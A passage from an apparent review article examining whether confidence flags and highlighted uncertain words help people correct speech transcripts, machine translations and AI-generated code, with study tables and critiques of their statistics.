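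The values of g and l may also change as the flags improve. People may learn to trust better flags and check unflagged words even less, which would raise the loss on each remaining unflagged error. The rule also counts a wrong "the" the same as a wrong dosage and leaves out the time people spend on false flags.

### Nine recognizers and a live correction task

In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested whether newer recognizers produce better flags. They ran 90 three-minute English recordings through nine systems and compared the confidence scores with the actual errors.

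| Recognizer | Word error rate | Flag precision | Flag recall | Correlation of average confidence with a transcript's error rate | Correlation of word confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 0.52 | 0.56 | −0.64 | 0.41 |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.46 | 0.36 | −0.42 | 0.27 |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.55 | 0.59 | −0.84 | 0.54 |
| Google | 24% | 0.41 | 0.50 | −0.57 | 0.31 |
| IBM | 15% | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.88 | 0.52 |
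| Rev AI | 8% | 0.49 | 0.64 | −0.73 | 0.49 |
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.49 | 0.50 | −0.63 | 0.43 |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.54 | 0.41 | −0.78 | 0.40 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.48 | 0.54 | −0.61 | 0.51 |

About half of the flags were false, and the flags caught only about half of the errors. Average recall was 0.52, almost exactly the break-even point calculated above. That figure is optimistic because Kuhn and colleagues picked the best threshold for each transcript using the known errors, which an editor doesn't have. They also left out missing words, because these systems give no score for words they don't output. Judging by the average error rates, missing words made up nearly a fifth of all errors, and counting them would lower average recall to roughly 0.43.

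Kuhn and colleagues then asked 36 native German speakers to correct three Whisper transcripts with word error rates of about 6%. Each recording played only once, and participants edited as they listened. Each participant worked under three conditions: no flags, a balanced setting that put a wavy red underline beneath about 4% of words, and a high setting that underlined 13–21%. Participants were warned in the instructions that some correct words would be flagged and some errors would not.

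The corrections lowered the word error rate by 47% with no flags, 48% with the balanced setting and 45% with the high setting, and the differences were not significant. But with the balanced setting, the odds that participants edited an error were 2.6 times as high if it was underlined. Part of that gap may arise because a garbled word is probably both easier to notice and more likely to get a low confidence score. With the high setting, the odds ratio fell to 1.3 and was no longer significant, so underlining more words seems to have made each underline less effective.

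The balanced flags can't have had high recall. If 6% of words are wrong and 4% are underlined, recall is at most about two thirds. If half of the underlines are false, as in the English test, it is only about one third. At that recall, the break-even formula with Vertanen and Kristensson's gain and loss predicts that flags lower detection by nearly 4 points, but Kuhn and colleagues found no loss. Perhaps people didn't neglect unflagged words because they heard the whole recording at its own pace and couldn't skip ahead to the next flag. The study could also have missed a loss of that size, since it had only 36 participants and their results varied widely.

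Opinions were similarly split, with 18 participants favoring the balanced flags and 16 favoring no flags. Sixteen participants commented on the flags, of whom 10 called them irritating and 7 said they had started to ignore them.

### Whole transcripts, segments and words

The last two columns of the table compare confidence for whole transcripts and for single words in the same data. A transcript's average confidence tracks its error rate fairly well, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.88. Individual word scores track correctness less well, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.54. Averaging over more than 400 words removes much of the noise in individual scores. IBM's recognizer had the strongest correlation for whole transcripts, yet it left 40% of its errors unflagged, and nearly half of its flags were false.

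The contrast is real but smaller than it looks, because the two columns use different kinds of correlation and the word-level kind tends to stay low when only a few words in a hundred are wrong. The AUROC for single words, which doesn't have this problem, ranged from 0.68 to 0.87. An average can help a manager decide which of 90 recordings to send to an editor but, like any answer-level signal, it doesn't show where the errors are. Some products offer both levels. The Sonix transcript editor can colour each word by confidence and report how many words in the whole file are doubtful (Jennings, *How do I use Sonix's heatmap to identify potential errors*). The help page describes this heatmap as a supplement to editing, not a replacement.

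An uncertainty signal can also apply to a segment, a stretch of up to about 15 words, instead of a single word or the whole transcript. In *Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces*, Sperber, Neubig and colleagues used segments to choose what people should work on. They transcribed four TED talks automatically and selected the segments that consisted mostly of low-confidence words. These segments contained 53% of the text and had a word error rate of 21.2%, against 2.5% in the rest. By these figures, an editor who worked only on the selected segments would see about 90% of the errors, far above any of the break-even values for recall discussed so far. But the editor would still have to check about half of the text, and flagging half of the words individually might reveal as many errors.

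Within the selected segments, Sperber and colleagues tested whether colouring individual words helped. Nine transcribers with different levels of training worked in four ways, and each segment went through all four. A statistical model that adjusted for differences between transcribers and segments gave these remaining word error rates:

| Way of working | Word error rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| No human correction | 17.6% |
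| Typing from scratch, without seeing the automatic text | 21.2% |
| Editing the automatic text | 13.1% |
| Editing, with doubtful words in red | 13.4% |
| Retyping everything, with doubtful words in red | 14.4% |

The red words made no significant difference to accuracy and almost none to speed. Marking individual words seems to have added little once the program had chosen the segment, perhaps because people had to go through the whole segment anyway. Retyping, which forces a person to attend to every word, flagged or not, worked better than editing where the automatic text had a word error rate above roughly 20–30%. Sperber and colleagues didn't include a group that edited complete talks, so the study can't show how many errors survive in the skipped segments compared with ordinary proofreading.

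*Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2025) tested signals for a whole phrase, intended for people who can't look at a screen. Forty-eight sighted online workers each dictated 40 phrases of 5 to 10 words, listened to a synthetic voice read back the recognizer's transcript, and said whether it contained an error. When confidence in the whole phrase fell below 0.93, the program either slowed the entire phrase or played a beep before it.

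| Playback | Correct judgments | Listening and answering time |
|---|---|---|
| Always at normal speed | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| Always slow | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Slow only when uncertain | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
| Beep when uncertain | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

Selective slowing raised accuracy by a relative 12% compared with slowing everything. Its 5-point advantage over normal speed was not significant (p = .1), so it is unclear whether the signal helped at all. Accuracy here also includes correctly accepting a phrase with no errors, so it differs from the error detection rate.

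The signal alone could have produced much of that accuracy. In a pilot test, the 0.93 threshold flagged 85% of the phrases with errors and 25% of those without. A listener who ignored the words and reported an error whenever the voice slowed down would therefore have been right between 75% and 85% of the time. People who notice an error may still not know where it is. Across all four conditions, participants located only 49% of errors, and only 2% of the words that the recognizer had added.

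### Why people relax where nothing is marked

With a recall of 0.6, an editor who read only the highlighted words would leave 40% of the errors in place. Many designers still hope that flags will spare people from reading everything. *Pisets* (2026), which presents a recognition system for lectures and interviews, lists quick correction "without the need to read the whole transcription" among the benefits of highlighting.

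It makes some sense for readers short of time to check unmarked text less closely than underlined text. In Vertanen and Kristensson's experiment, 8.5% of all words were wrong, compared with about 4% of the words without a visible underline. But that is still about one error in every 25 words, and readers may treat unmarked text as safer than that.

Spell-checkers have a similar effect. In one experiment, 65 university students edited a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five that it missed (such as "role-out" for "roll-out") and five correct passages that it flagged by mistake. The checker helped students with lower verbal test scores fix as many flagged errors as the others. But students with high scores left nearly twice as many unflagged errors when the checker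 was on, and lost their advantage over the weaker group. Both groups also introduced errors by following false flags. In results for 33 undergraduates, the high scorers made 5 errors on average without the checker and 16 with it, while the lower scorers made 12.3 and 17. These totals combine missed errors and newly introduced ones.

Skilled professionals may be affected as well. In breast cancer screening, software can mark suspicious areas of an X-ray with prompts, and a film reader then decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 film readers 60 cases with prompts. Thirty of the patients had cancer, and the researchers chose the cases so that the software had missed 20 of these cancers. Another 19 readers examined the same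 films without prompts.

| What the software had done | Cancers recalled by readers with prompts | Cancers recalled by readers without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |

Six experienced readers later reviewed the cancers, and their comments suggested that six cases had probably been invisible on film. Excluding those, the rates for completely unmarked cancers were still 33% against 54%. Readers also seem to have had little idea how badly the software was doing. Only ten of those with prompts answered a questionnaire, and four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in an earlier trial. It had missed about twice that proportion.

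The size of the gap is hard to interpret, however, because Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the two groups at random. The group with prompts did worse even on cancers that the software had marked correctly, and it also recalled fewer healthy patients (10%, against 14%). If a recalled cancer counts as a hit, the overall rates give a d′ of about 1.3 with prompts and 1.5 without, and a c of about 0.6 with prompts and 0.3 without. A higher c here means that readers were more reluctant to recall anyone, so much of the difference between the groups was in response bias, which the prompts or the choice of readers could have caused.

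Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) avoided this problem in *CAD in mammography* by reanalysing a trial in which the same 50 readers had seen the same films with and without prompts. The software had correctly marked 48 of the 82 cancerous features in the less obvious cancer cases. With prompts, readers were 2.0 points more likely to find a marked feature suspicious and 3.7 points less likely to find one of the others suspicious. Both effects were significant but far smaller than the gap between the two groups in 2004.

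The break-even rule explains why these prompts didn't help overall. With a gain of 2.0 points and a loss of 3.7, recall had to exceed 0.65, but it was only 48/82, or 0.59. The net effect was a 0.4-point decline, too small to distinguish from zero. The trial had originally reported that the prompts had no effect, and the analysis by Alberdi and colleagues rules out the explanation that readers ignored them.

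Researchers disagree about why reviewers miss things that have no prompt. Reviewers may stop searching too early when they see no prompt. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues raised the possibility that reviewers do notice something odd but take the missing prompt as a sign that it is harmless. In 2008 they also objected to the word "complacency", which other researchers often use for this behaviour. They argued that some dependence on prompts may be unavoidable when most prompts are false and most unmarked films are normal, and that only a change in the software could reduce it. In transcript review, an instruction to read every word could help people who stop searching, but it wouldn't help someone who notices a strange word and accepts it because it has no underline.

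A third explanation is that bright marks capture attention automatically and draw the eye away from everything else. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested this by replacing marks on the X-ray with a written message beside the image. Across four experiments, 152 people without medical training searched for simulated cancers, which were present in 10% of the images. Overall, participants still missed more cancers when the software had not announced one, so a signal about the whole image can produce the effect without a mark on it.

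The effect was stronger when every image carried a message, such as "Cancer Absent", than when a message appeared only for suspected cancers. People apparently relax more when they see an all-clear message than when they see no message. If that carries over to text, colouring confident words green, as LLM-FACETS does, could be riskier than leaving them plain. However, in one of the four experiments, where the message was "Cancer Likely" and appeared only on some images, people missed more of the cancers marked with the message than of the unmarked ones, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. The study also had no condition without any messages, so it can't show whether the absence of a message on an image made people perform worse than they would have unaided.

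### Asking for a second hearing

Two papers from late 2026 try to resolve doubtful words instead of just marking them. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, had a recognizer ask the speaker to repeat doubtful passages while the conversation was still going on. For this they trained a scorer to predict which tokens would come out differently if the recording were clearer. They tested it on meetings and dinner parties recorded with distant microphones and compared it with an entropy score. The recall figures cover only errors that a clearer recording would fix:

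| Recordings | Entropy: recall at 50% precision | Trained scorer: recall at 50% precision | Trained scorer: recall at 70% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI meetings | 24% | 62% | 33% |
| NOTSOFAR-1 meetings | 29% | 69% | 39% |
| CHiME-6 dinner parties | 50% | 80% | 49% |
| DiPCo dinner parties | 29% | 37% | 10% |

If designers allow half of the flags to be false, the trained scorer's recall exceeds the tentative break-even level of one half in three of the four collections, while entropy's recall does not clearly exceed it in any. If they allow only 30% to be false, the trained scorer falls below that level in all four. So for noisy conversations, designers must still choose between many false flags and many unflagged errors, even with the much better trained scorer.

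Parashar and colleagues grouped tokens into spans, because noise tends to damage several words in a row and one question about a phrase is less tiresome than several about single words. Their score for each token estimates how many errors a repetition would correct:

m = e × [(1 − d) + d × ℓ]

Here e is the chance that a repetition would correct something, d is the chance that the problem is missing words, and ℓ is the likely number of missing words. With invented values of 0.6, 0.5 and 3, m is 1.2. The program asks for a repetition when the expected corrections in a span outweigh the interruption and the extra words the speaker must say. It quotes the words on either side and asks what came between them. A language model then rewrites only that span.

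In the AMI meetings, this removed 16% of word errors when the repetition came from a recording made close to the speaker, and 23% when it came from a synthetic voice. A language model that corrected the transcript without asking any questions removed 6%. No live speakers took part, so we don't know how well people would tolerate the interruptions. Nobody measured whether readers of the corrected transcript would check the remaining text less carefully.

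Hernandez, Luna and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Pictograms for Repairing Multilingual ASR Errors*, plan to let a listener decide which word is right. For each doubtful word in a French or Spanish transcript, their interface will offer alternative words, a replay of the sound and sometimes a picture. A picture could lead the listener to the wrong word. For example, the French words "sans" (without), "sang" (blood) and "cent" (hundred) sound alike, but only blood is easy to draw. Citing Vertanen and Kristensson's warning about inaccurate confidence scores, Hernandez and colleagues intend to count both the errors people repair and the correct words they change to wrong ones. The study has no results yet.

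## Translation: professional editors working with marked spans

Errors are harder to count in a translation than in a transcript because a sentence can have many good translations and editors often change passages that were not wrong.

Correcting a machine translation is called post-editing. Post-editing software divides a document into segments, usually sentences, and displays each one beside its translation. A quality estimation system predicts how good the translation is without a human translation to compare it with. It can give each segment a single score, which helps an editor decide whether to accept the sentence, correct it or retranslate it. Or it can flag individual words, which directs the editor to the likely errors within the sentence.

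### Scores for whole segments

Turchi, Negri and Federico (2015), in *MT Quality Estimation for Computer-assisted Translation*, had four professionals correct a machine translation of an English software manual into Italian. For half of the 847 segments, a green label meant that correcting the translation should be faster than starting again, and a red label meant the opposite. The other segments had a neutral grey label. The dividing line was 0.4 on this measure of editing:

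HTER = (words inserted + deleted + replaced + shifts of word order) / words in the corrected version

A 20-word sentence that needs eight changes is therefore just within the green range. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each translator's earlier edits, and the classifiers assigned the right colour about 80% of the time.

The translators took 8.1 seconds per word with coloured labels and 9.6 with grey ones, but their times varied so much that the difference was not significant (p = .33). After adjusting for each person's usual pace, Turchi and colleagues found that translators were faster on the coloured segments in 51.7% of comparisons, which was significant (p = .039) but barely above the 50% expected by chance. The benefit was clearest for sentences of 6 to 20 words that needed a moderate amount of correction, where coloured labels saved about 0.7 seconds per word.

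Translators edited almost the same amount in both conditions, with average HTERs of 0.239 and 0.241. Turchi and colleagues took this as evidence that translators did not mistake a green label for approval. But the averages could also be this close if translators made fewer edits to green segments and more to red ones, and nobody counted the errors that remained.

Liu, Dai and Li (2025), in *Introducing Quality Estimation to Machine Translation Post-editing Workflow*, reported a larger gain in speed. They gave 31 translation students English news texts with Chinese translations, which the software graded A, B or C. The students took 0.95 seconds per word with grades and 1.27 without (p = .02). However, all the students edited texts without grades first and different texts with grades a week later, so practice could explain some or all of the gain. Eight of the 12 students interviewed believed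 the grades improved the quality of their work, but the study measured only time.

Liu and colleagues review earlier studies with conflicting results. Escartin, Béchara and Orăsan (2017) found in *Questing for Quality Estimation A User Study* that scores reduced editing time, especially when the scores were accurate. Teixeira and O'Brien (2017) found no significant effect even with accurate scores.

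These studies show little about whether segment scores help people catch errors. Better evidence comes from an experiment in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), which asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give patients Google's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from hospital discharge instructions. The physicians first decided without help. Then 30 saw a three-level quality label for each sentence, and the other 35 saw a backtranslation, the Chinese text machine-translated back into English.

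The researchers scored each decision by whether it was right and how confident the physician was, and confident mistakes lowered the score most. The average score rose significantly with quality labels, from 11.2 to 19.6, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with backtranslations. However, the labels were poor at identifying dangerous errors. Of the nine translations that posed at least a moderate clinical risk, the system gave only two its lowest rating and gave two others its highest. For one medication instruction with a highly risky translation, 94% of the physicians with a backtranslation refused to pass it on, compared with 53% of those with a label.

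Part of that difference was bias, since the backtranslation group did worse on correct translations and was probably more inclined to reject everything. Still, physicians can compare the words of a backtranslation with the original, while a reassuring label gives them no reason to look further. When Mehandru and colleagues asked what feedback would be most useful, the physicians wanted both a verdict on the whole translation and an explanation of where the errors were.

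It is unclear whether scoring whole segments or flagging individual words helps editors more. Liu and colleagues describe an editing tool, IntelliCAT, that did both and made editing faster. But it also suggested alternative translations, so the gain can't be attributed to either signal.

### The QE4PE experiment

Flagging doubtful words could save an editor from searching the whole sentence. But in *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021) warned that wrong flags might make translators miss errors or waste time on correct text. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested word flags with 42 professional translators. Six corrected the texts in advance to provide one set of flags, 24 did the main editing, and 12 judged the results.

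The texts were English biomedical abstracts and social media posts, which an open translation model called NLLB had translated into Italian and Dutch. In the main task, each editor worked through 325 segments, or 6,759 English words. The researchers had already ranked the editors by speed in a trial round. For each language, they then randomly assigned one fast, one average and one slow editor to each of four conditions:

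- **No flags.**
- **Uncertainty flags.** The researchers ran the translation model ten times with random parts of its network switched off, and flagged the words whose log-probabilities varied most.
- **Detector flags.** These came from XCOMET-XXL, a separate model trained on errors that people had marked in other translations.
- **Consensus flags.** Three other professionals had corrected the same text. A word that two of them had changed got a minor flag, and one that all three had changed got a major flag.

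Sarti and colleagues included the consensus flags to estimate how much a far better detector could help. Flags covered 12% to 20% of the text, depending on language and condition. A flag disappeared once the editor changed the word, and editors could also clear all the flags in a segment.

### Speed and the amount of editing

No type of flag made editing systematically faster, and speed varied far more between individual editors than between conditions. Sarti and colleagues also compared each editor's pace in the main task with their pace on later texts without flags. Of the editors who had seen flags, two-thirds were slower with them on biomedical abstracts, by up to a factor of two, but two-thirds were faster with them on social media posts, by up to a factor of three, possibly because checking a flagged medical term takes longer than fixing an awkward phrase in a post.

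It is unclear whether flags sped up the Italian editors. Sarti and colleagues write that the flags did, but in their statistical model of editing time, the added effects for flags in Italian are positive, which should mean slower editing.

Flags increased editing in Italian and reduced it in Dutch. Italian editors changed 5% of the characters when they worked without flags and 12–16% when they had them. Dutch editors changed 14% without flags and 9–11% with them. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may affect how translators respond to flags.

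A simpler explanation is possible, at least for Dutch. Each language had only three editors without flags, one from each speed group. The table compares each one with the three editors of similar speed who had flags. The percentages are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages.

| Editor's speed | Italian: one editor without flags | Italian: three editors with flags | Dutch: one editor without flags | Dutch: three editors with flags |
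|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4% | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| Average | 10% | 19% | 26% | 10% |
| Slow | 4% | 16% | 14% | 15% |

In Italian, editors with flags changed more text in every speed group. In Dutch, the whole reduction in editing comes from the middle group, where one editor without flags changed about a quarter of the text. If that person usually edits heavily, flags may not have reduced editing in Dutch.

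### Finding errors or prompting edits

Editors who saw flags changed flagged text more often than unflagged text, but that alone doesn't show that the flags were accurate, because an editor may feel obliged to change a coloured word. To separate these effects, Sarti and colleagues took the flags from each condition and checked how often editors who saw no flags had changed the same text. If those editors had changed it often, the flags marked text that people would change anyway. Any further editing by people who saw the flags was probably a response to seeing them.

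The table gives the share of characters changed. The figures for unflagged text are calculated from ratios that Sarti and colleagues published.

| Language and flags | Flagged text: editors who saw the flags | Flagged text: editors who didn't | Unflagged text: editors who saw the flags | Unflagged text: editors who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, uncertainty | 25% | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| Italian, detector | 28% | 14% | 14% | 4% |
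| Italian, consensus | 37% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Dutch, uncertainty | 20% | 22% | 8% | 12% |
| Dutch, detector | 24% | 28% | 7% | 12% |
| Dutch, consensus | 26% | 28% | 6% | 11% |

All three types of flag predicted edits better than chance. Even editors who never saw the flags changed the flagged text about two to six times as often as the rest. For flags that Sarti and colleagues placed at random, the ratio was only about 1.2.

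In Italian, editors who saw the flags edited flagged text roughly twice as much as editors who didn't, and unflagged text two to four times as much. So there is no sign that they neglected unflagged text. Either the flags made them more suspicious of everything, or the three editors without flags happened to make unusually few changes.

The Dutch editors treated flagged text much the same whether or not they saw the flags, but those who saw them changed less of the unflagged text. They may have read it less carefully because it wasn't flagged, as Vertanen and Kristensson's participants may have done with transcripts. But the same heavy editor could also have produced this pattern.

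The projection also gives a rough estimate of coverage. The two automatic methods flagged only 24–37% of the text that editors changed without seeing flags, while the consensus flags covered 55% of it in Italian and 40% in Dutch. The automatic flags fell short of the tentative break-even recall of 50% estimated from the transcription data, but the comparison is loose because some edits were matters of taste, not corrections.

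If a flag leads an editor to fix an error that all three editors without flags missed, projection counts the correction as prompted editing, just as it would count a needless change. To tell the two apart, researchers have to check whether the finished translations contain fewer errors.

### Planted errors and the errors left behind

Before the main task, Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors in the translations. For example, they turned "No significant differences were found" into its opposite and replaced one enzyme with another. They also chose 148 segments at random and had other translators mark the remaining errors in each edited version.

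| Flags | Planted errors with a flag | Planted errors edited | Major errors left in Italian | Major errors left in Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |
| Detector | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |
| Consensus | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |

The counts of major errors are averages over three editors. Before editing, the same segments contained 55 major errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch.

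Sarti and colleagues report that editors edited 16–20% more of the planted errors with flags, but the difference is in percentage points. Editors without flags edited 44% of these errors, so the relative increase is about 40%. This is the study's best evidence that flags help people catch errors, but each condition had only six editors, so one or two careful people could account for much of the increase.

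Much of the gain also comes from three errors, all wrong acronyms in one document. None of the six editors without flags fixed any of them, while editors in the other conditions fixed some. Without those three errors, the advantage of flags falls to between 8 and 13 points.

Better recall didn't lead to more corrections. The uncertainty flags covered every planted error in both languages, yet editors left 40% of those errors unchanged. They did no better than editors with detector flags, which missed more than a third of the errors. Three of the six editors without flags changed the reversed finding, but only two of the six with uncertainty flags did, although it was flagged for all of them. A sentence with a wrong number or a missing "no" can look normal until someone compares it with the source, so a flag alone may not reveal the problem. Editors with uncertainty flags also left 75–80%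 of the flagged text unchanged, and may have grown used to dismissing flags.

The detector flagged six of the planted errors in both languages and missed three in both. Editors who saw the detector's flags changed the six flagged errors 78% of the time, compared with 61% for editors without flags. For the three missed errors, the rates were 36% and 39%. The gain seems to be limited to flagged errors, though three errors are far too few to establish whether editors neglected the unflagged ones.

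The results are much less favourable when measured by the errors that remained in the 148 segments. Italian editors with uncertainty flags changed more than twice as much text as those without flags, yet left more than twice as many major errors. Consensus flags had the best result in Italian but the worst in Dutch. Each figure comes from three editors, so a large benefit and a large harm both remain possible. Ratings of overall quality were also inconclusive, because editors improved the translations considerably in all four conditions and the differences between conditions were small.

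### What the editors thought of the flags

Most editors thought the flags were reasonably accurate but not useful. They generally said the flags had not influenced their choices or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called the flags "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes." Some had noticed unflagged errors and decided to ignore the flags and check every sentence, which is probably the safest response to incomplete flags.

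Editors didn't find the consensus flags more useful, even though the flags came from other professionals. Only one of the six people who worked with these flags said they made editing faster and easier.

The editors' opinion conflicts with the results for planted errors, but it is easy to see how both could be true. A gain of 16 to 19 points amounts to about two more of the 13 planted errors per editor, spread over nearly 7,000 words. An editor has no way of knowing which errors would have gone unnoticed without a flag. Unhelpful flags, on the other hand, are obvious. Even with consensus flags, editors left 63% of the flagged characters unchanged in Italian and 74% in Dutch. (These figures somewhat overstate the share of false flags, because an editor who changes only the ending of a flagged word leaves its other letters as they were.)

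The editors may also have been right about the automatic flags, which did not consistently reduce the number of major errors. Their opinions are weaker evidence about the consensus flags in Italian, where editors left 6 major errors, compared with 19 without flags.

Sarti and colleagues conclude that editors may not find flags useful even if the flags become more accurate. Part of the difficulty is that professionals disagree about what needs changing. The researchers compared each of the three advance translators with the consensus of all three and found an average precision of only about 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic methods scored between 0.16 and 0.31, so they have room to improve, but even ideal flags would mark words that some editors consider fine. A follow-up by Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*,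 evaluated 14 ways of scoring words and examined disagreement among human annotators. It didn't test how flags affect editors, so it doesn't make up for the small groups in the first experiment.

Word flags may be even less useful to people who can't read the translation. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat asked people who knew only one language to decide whether a machine translation was good enough to share, first without help and then with one of four kinds of feedback. Written explanations from a language model, backtranslations, and tables of questions and answers all led to better decisions, but highlighting the errors did not. People who don't know the language can't check a highlighted word against the source, as a professional can.

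## Code: highlighting tokens or scoring the whole completion

Errors in code are easier to confirm than errors in a translation, because a programmer can run the code. Researchers usually treat generated code as correct if it passes unit tests, which are short checks that it returns the right output for particular inputs. But tests cover only the cases that someone thought of, so people who use AI coding tools still have to read the generated code.

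Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested whether highlighting doubtful tokens helps programmers correct such code. The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but the researchers generated the code in June 2022 with OpenAI's Codex, which was far weaker than today's coding models.

### Two ways of choosing which tokens to highlight

Thirty employees of a large US technology company each corrected three short Python programs, which Codex had written as answers to practice exercises. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens with a low generation probability, and one on tokens that other programmers had often changed. The researchers randomized the order of the exercises and the type of highlighting on each. Participants had ten minutes per program and could run the unit tests at any time.

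To find out which tokens programmers change, Vasconcelos and colleagues had nine other people correct the programs beforehand, six for each program. They highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. They call this an edit model because it estimates how likely a programmer is to edit each token. They built it from corrections to the same programs that the thirty participants later saw, but a working tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. The experiment therefore shows something close to the best that edit-based highlights could achieve.

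The researchers highlighted tokens with a generation probability below 0.694, a threshold they chose so that both kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of text (205 and 203 characters across the three programs). The highlights also looked the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of the score's source better than most studies do. It doesn't compare highlighting tokens with scoring the whole completion, because all the highlights were on tokens.

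The two methods marked very different tokens. Low-probability highlights often fell on words such as "if" and "return" or on new variable names, where Codex could have continued in several reasonable ways. In a program that finds the most common word in a text, the edit model marked exactly the two tokens that had to change. The low-probability highlights covered one of these, along with a comment and some correct code.

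### Faster work, but no clear gain in correctness

| Average result | No highlights | Low-probability highlights | Edit-model highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per program | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Reached the ten-minute limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights, out of 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

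Participants were significantly faster with edit-model highlights than with low-probability ones (p = .003), but the speed advantage over no highlights was only marginally significant (p = .066). The differences in tests passed were not significant (p = .145), although a study of 30 people could easily miss a real gain of 12 points. Low-probability highlights had no significant benefit on any measure.

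The time limit makes both main outcomes harder to interpret. On two of the three exercises, everyone who finished early passed all the tests, so the test scores partly reflect who ran out of time. The limit probably also shrank the differences in speed, since it cut off the slowest attempts.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also recorded which tokens survived, meaning that the participant left them unchanged. As in the later translation experiment, they could compare the same tokens with and without highlights:

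| Tokens chosen by | Survived when highlighted | Survived when the program had no highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Edit model | 35% | 54% |
| Low generation probability | 74% | 77% |

Participants changed 46% of the tokens that the edit model would have marked when they saw no highlights, and 65% when those tokens were highlighted. Highlighting low-probability tokens raised the share changed by only about 3 points, so programmers did not simply edit whatever was highlighted. One participant said there were so many low-probability highlights "that it was noise, so I completely ignored it."

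By a rough calculation, the edit model's highlights did not make people edit unmarked code any less, though people may have neglected unmarked text in transcripts. Unmarked tokens survived 87% of the time, compared with 79% for all tokens in programs without highlights, but the 79% includes the tokens most in need of correction. The published averages imply that the edit model highlighted about 23% of tokens, and that the other 77% would have survived about 87% of the time even without highlights. Survival doesn't show whether the tokens were right, however, and several participants said they took the absence of a highlight as a sign that the code was correct.

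### The missing case in the base-7 exercise

One exercise was to write a function that converts a number to base 7, in which 10 becomes 13 (one seven and three ones). Codex's version put an unwanted 0 in every result. The edit model highlighted only that "0", and deleting it made the program pass every unit test. But the program still failed in a case that the tests did not cover, because it had no code for that case.

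An invented function with a similar fault shows how this can happen. It follows two rules:

1. If the number is 0, return "0".
2. Otherwise, convert the number of whole sevens by these same rules, and write the remainder after the result.

For 10, the second rule converts 1 and writes 3 after it. Converting 1 means converting 0 and writing 1 after it, so the function returns "013". If a programmer deletes the "0" from the first rule, the function correctly returns "13" for 10 but returns nothing for 0. The function needs a separate rule for 0, and highlighting can't mark that missing rule because no token in the original program corresponds to it.

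Three of the nine people who had edit-model highlights on this exercise failed to handle the missing case, as did three of the ten with low-probability highlights and two of the eleven with none. These numbers are too small to show that highlights made the mistake more likely. But people who made it with edit-model highlights submitted their code after 6.8 minutes on average, against 7.5 minutes for those without highlights, which may mean they stopped looking once they had dealt with the highlight. The tests did not cover the missing case, so the test scores above don't reflect this mistake.

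Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest marking the margin beside lines where something may be missing. They did not test the idea, and a tool would first have to detect that something was missing.

### What programmers said about levels

After the exercises, the participants discussed pictures of other designs, including one that gave the whole program a single score. Most disliked it because it would not help them find errors. One pointed out that with any score below 100%, "we still need to debug it." Another said they would probably discard the code and write their own if the score was low.

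Participants generally preferred token highlights but worried about having too many. One didn't want "a sea of color" and would assume that unmarked code was fine. Some proposed marking lines instead, or blocks of code that each do one job. Another participant said a single token can be too narrow, because code depends so closely on the code around it that one wrong token may make the whole function wrong. Almost everyone rejected exact percentages, though several liked the idea of darker and lighter shades.

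*Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar preference for larger units. The five developers interviewed favoured signals that covered several lines. In a survey of 153 others, 76 chose a design that coloured doubtful lines in a block of generated code, 55 chose a mark on autocompleted code, and 17 wanted neither. Both designs had a median usefulness rating of only 3 out of 5.

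These are opinions about pictures, and neither study measured how well people found bugs with line marks or whole-completion scores. Participants in the first study had also just used token highlights for up to twenty minutes, which may have affected their preference. When they ranked the tools they had used, thirteen put the edit-model version first, nine preferred no highlights and eight preferred the low-probability version. These rankings are also hard to interpret, because many participants seem to have judged the quality of the code, which varied by exercise.

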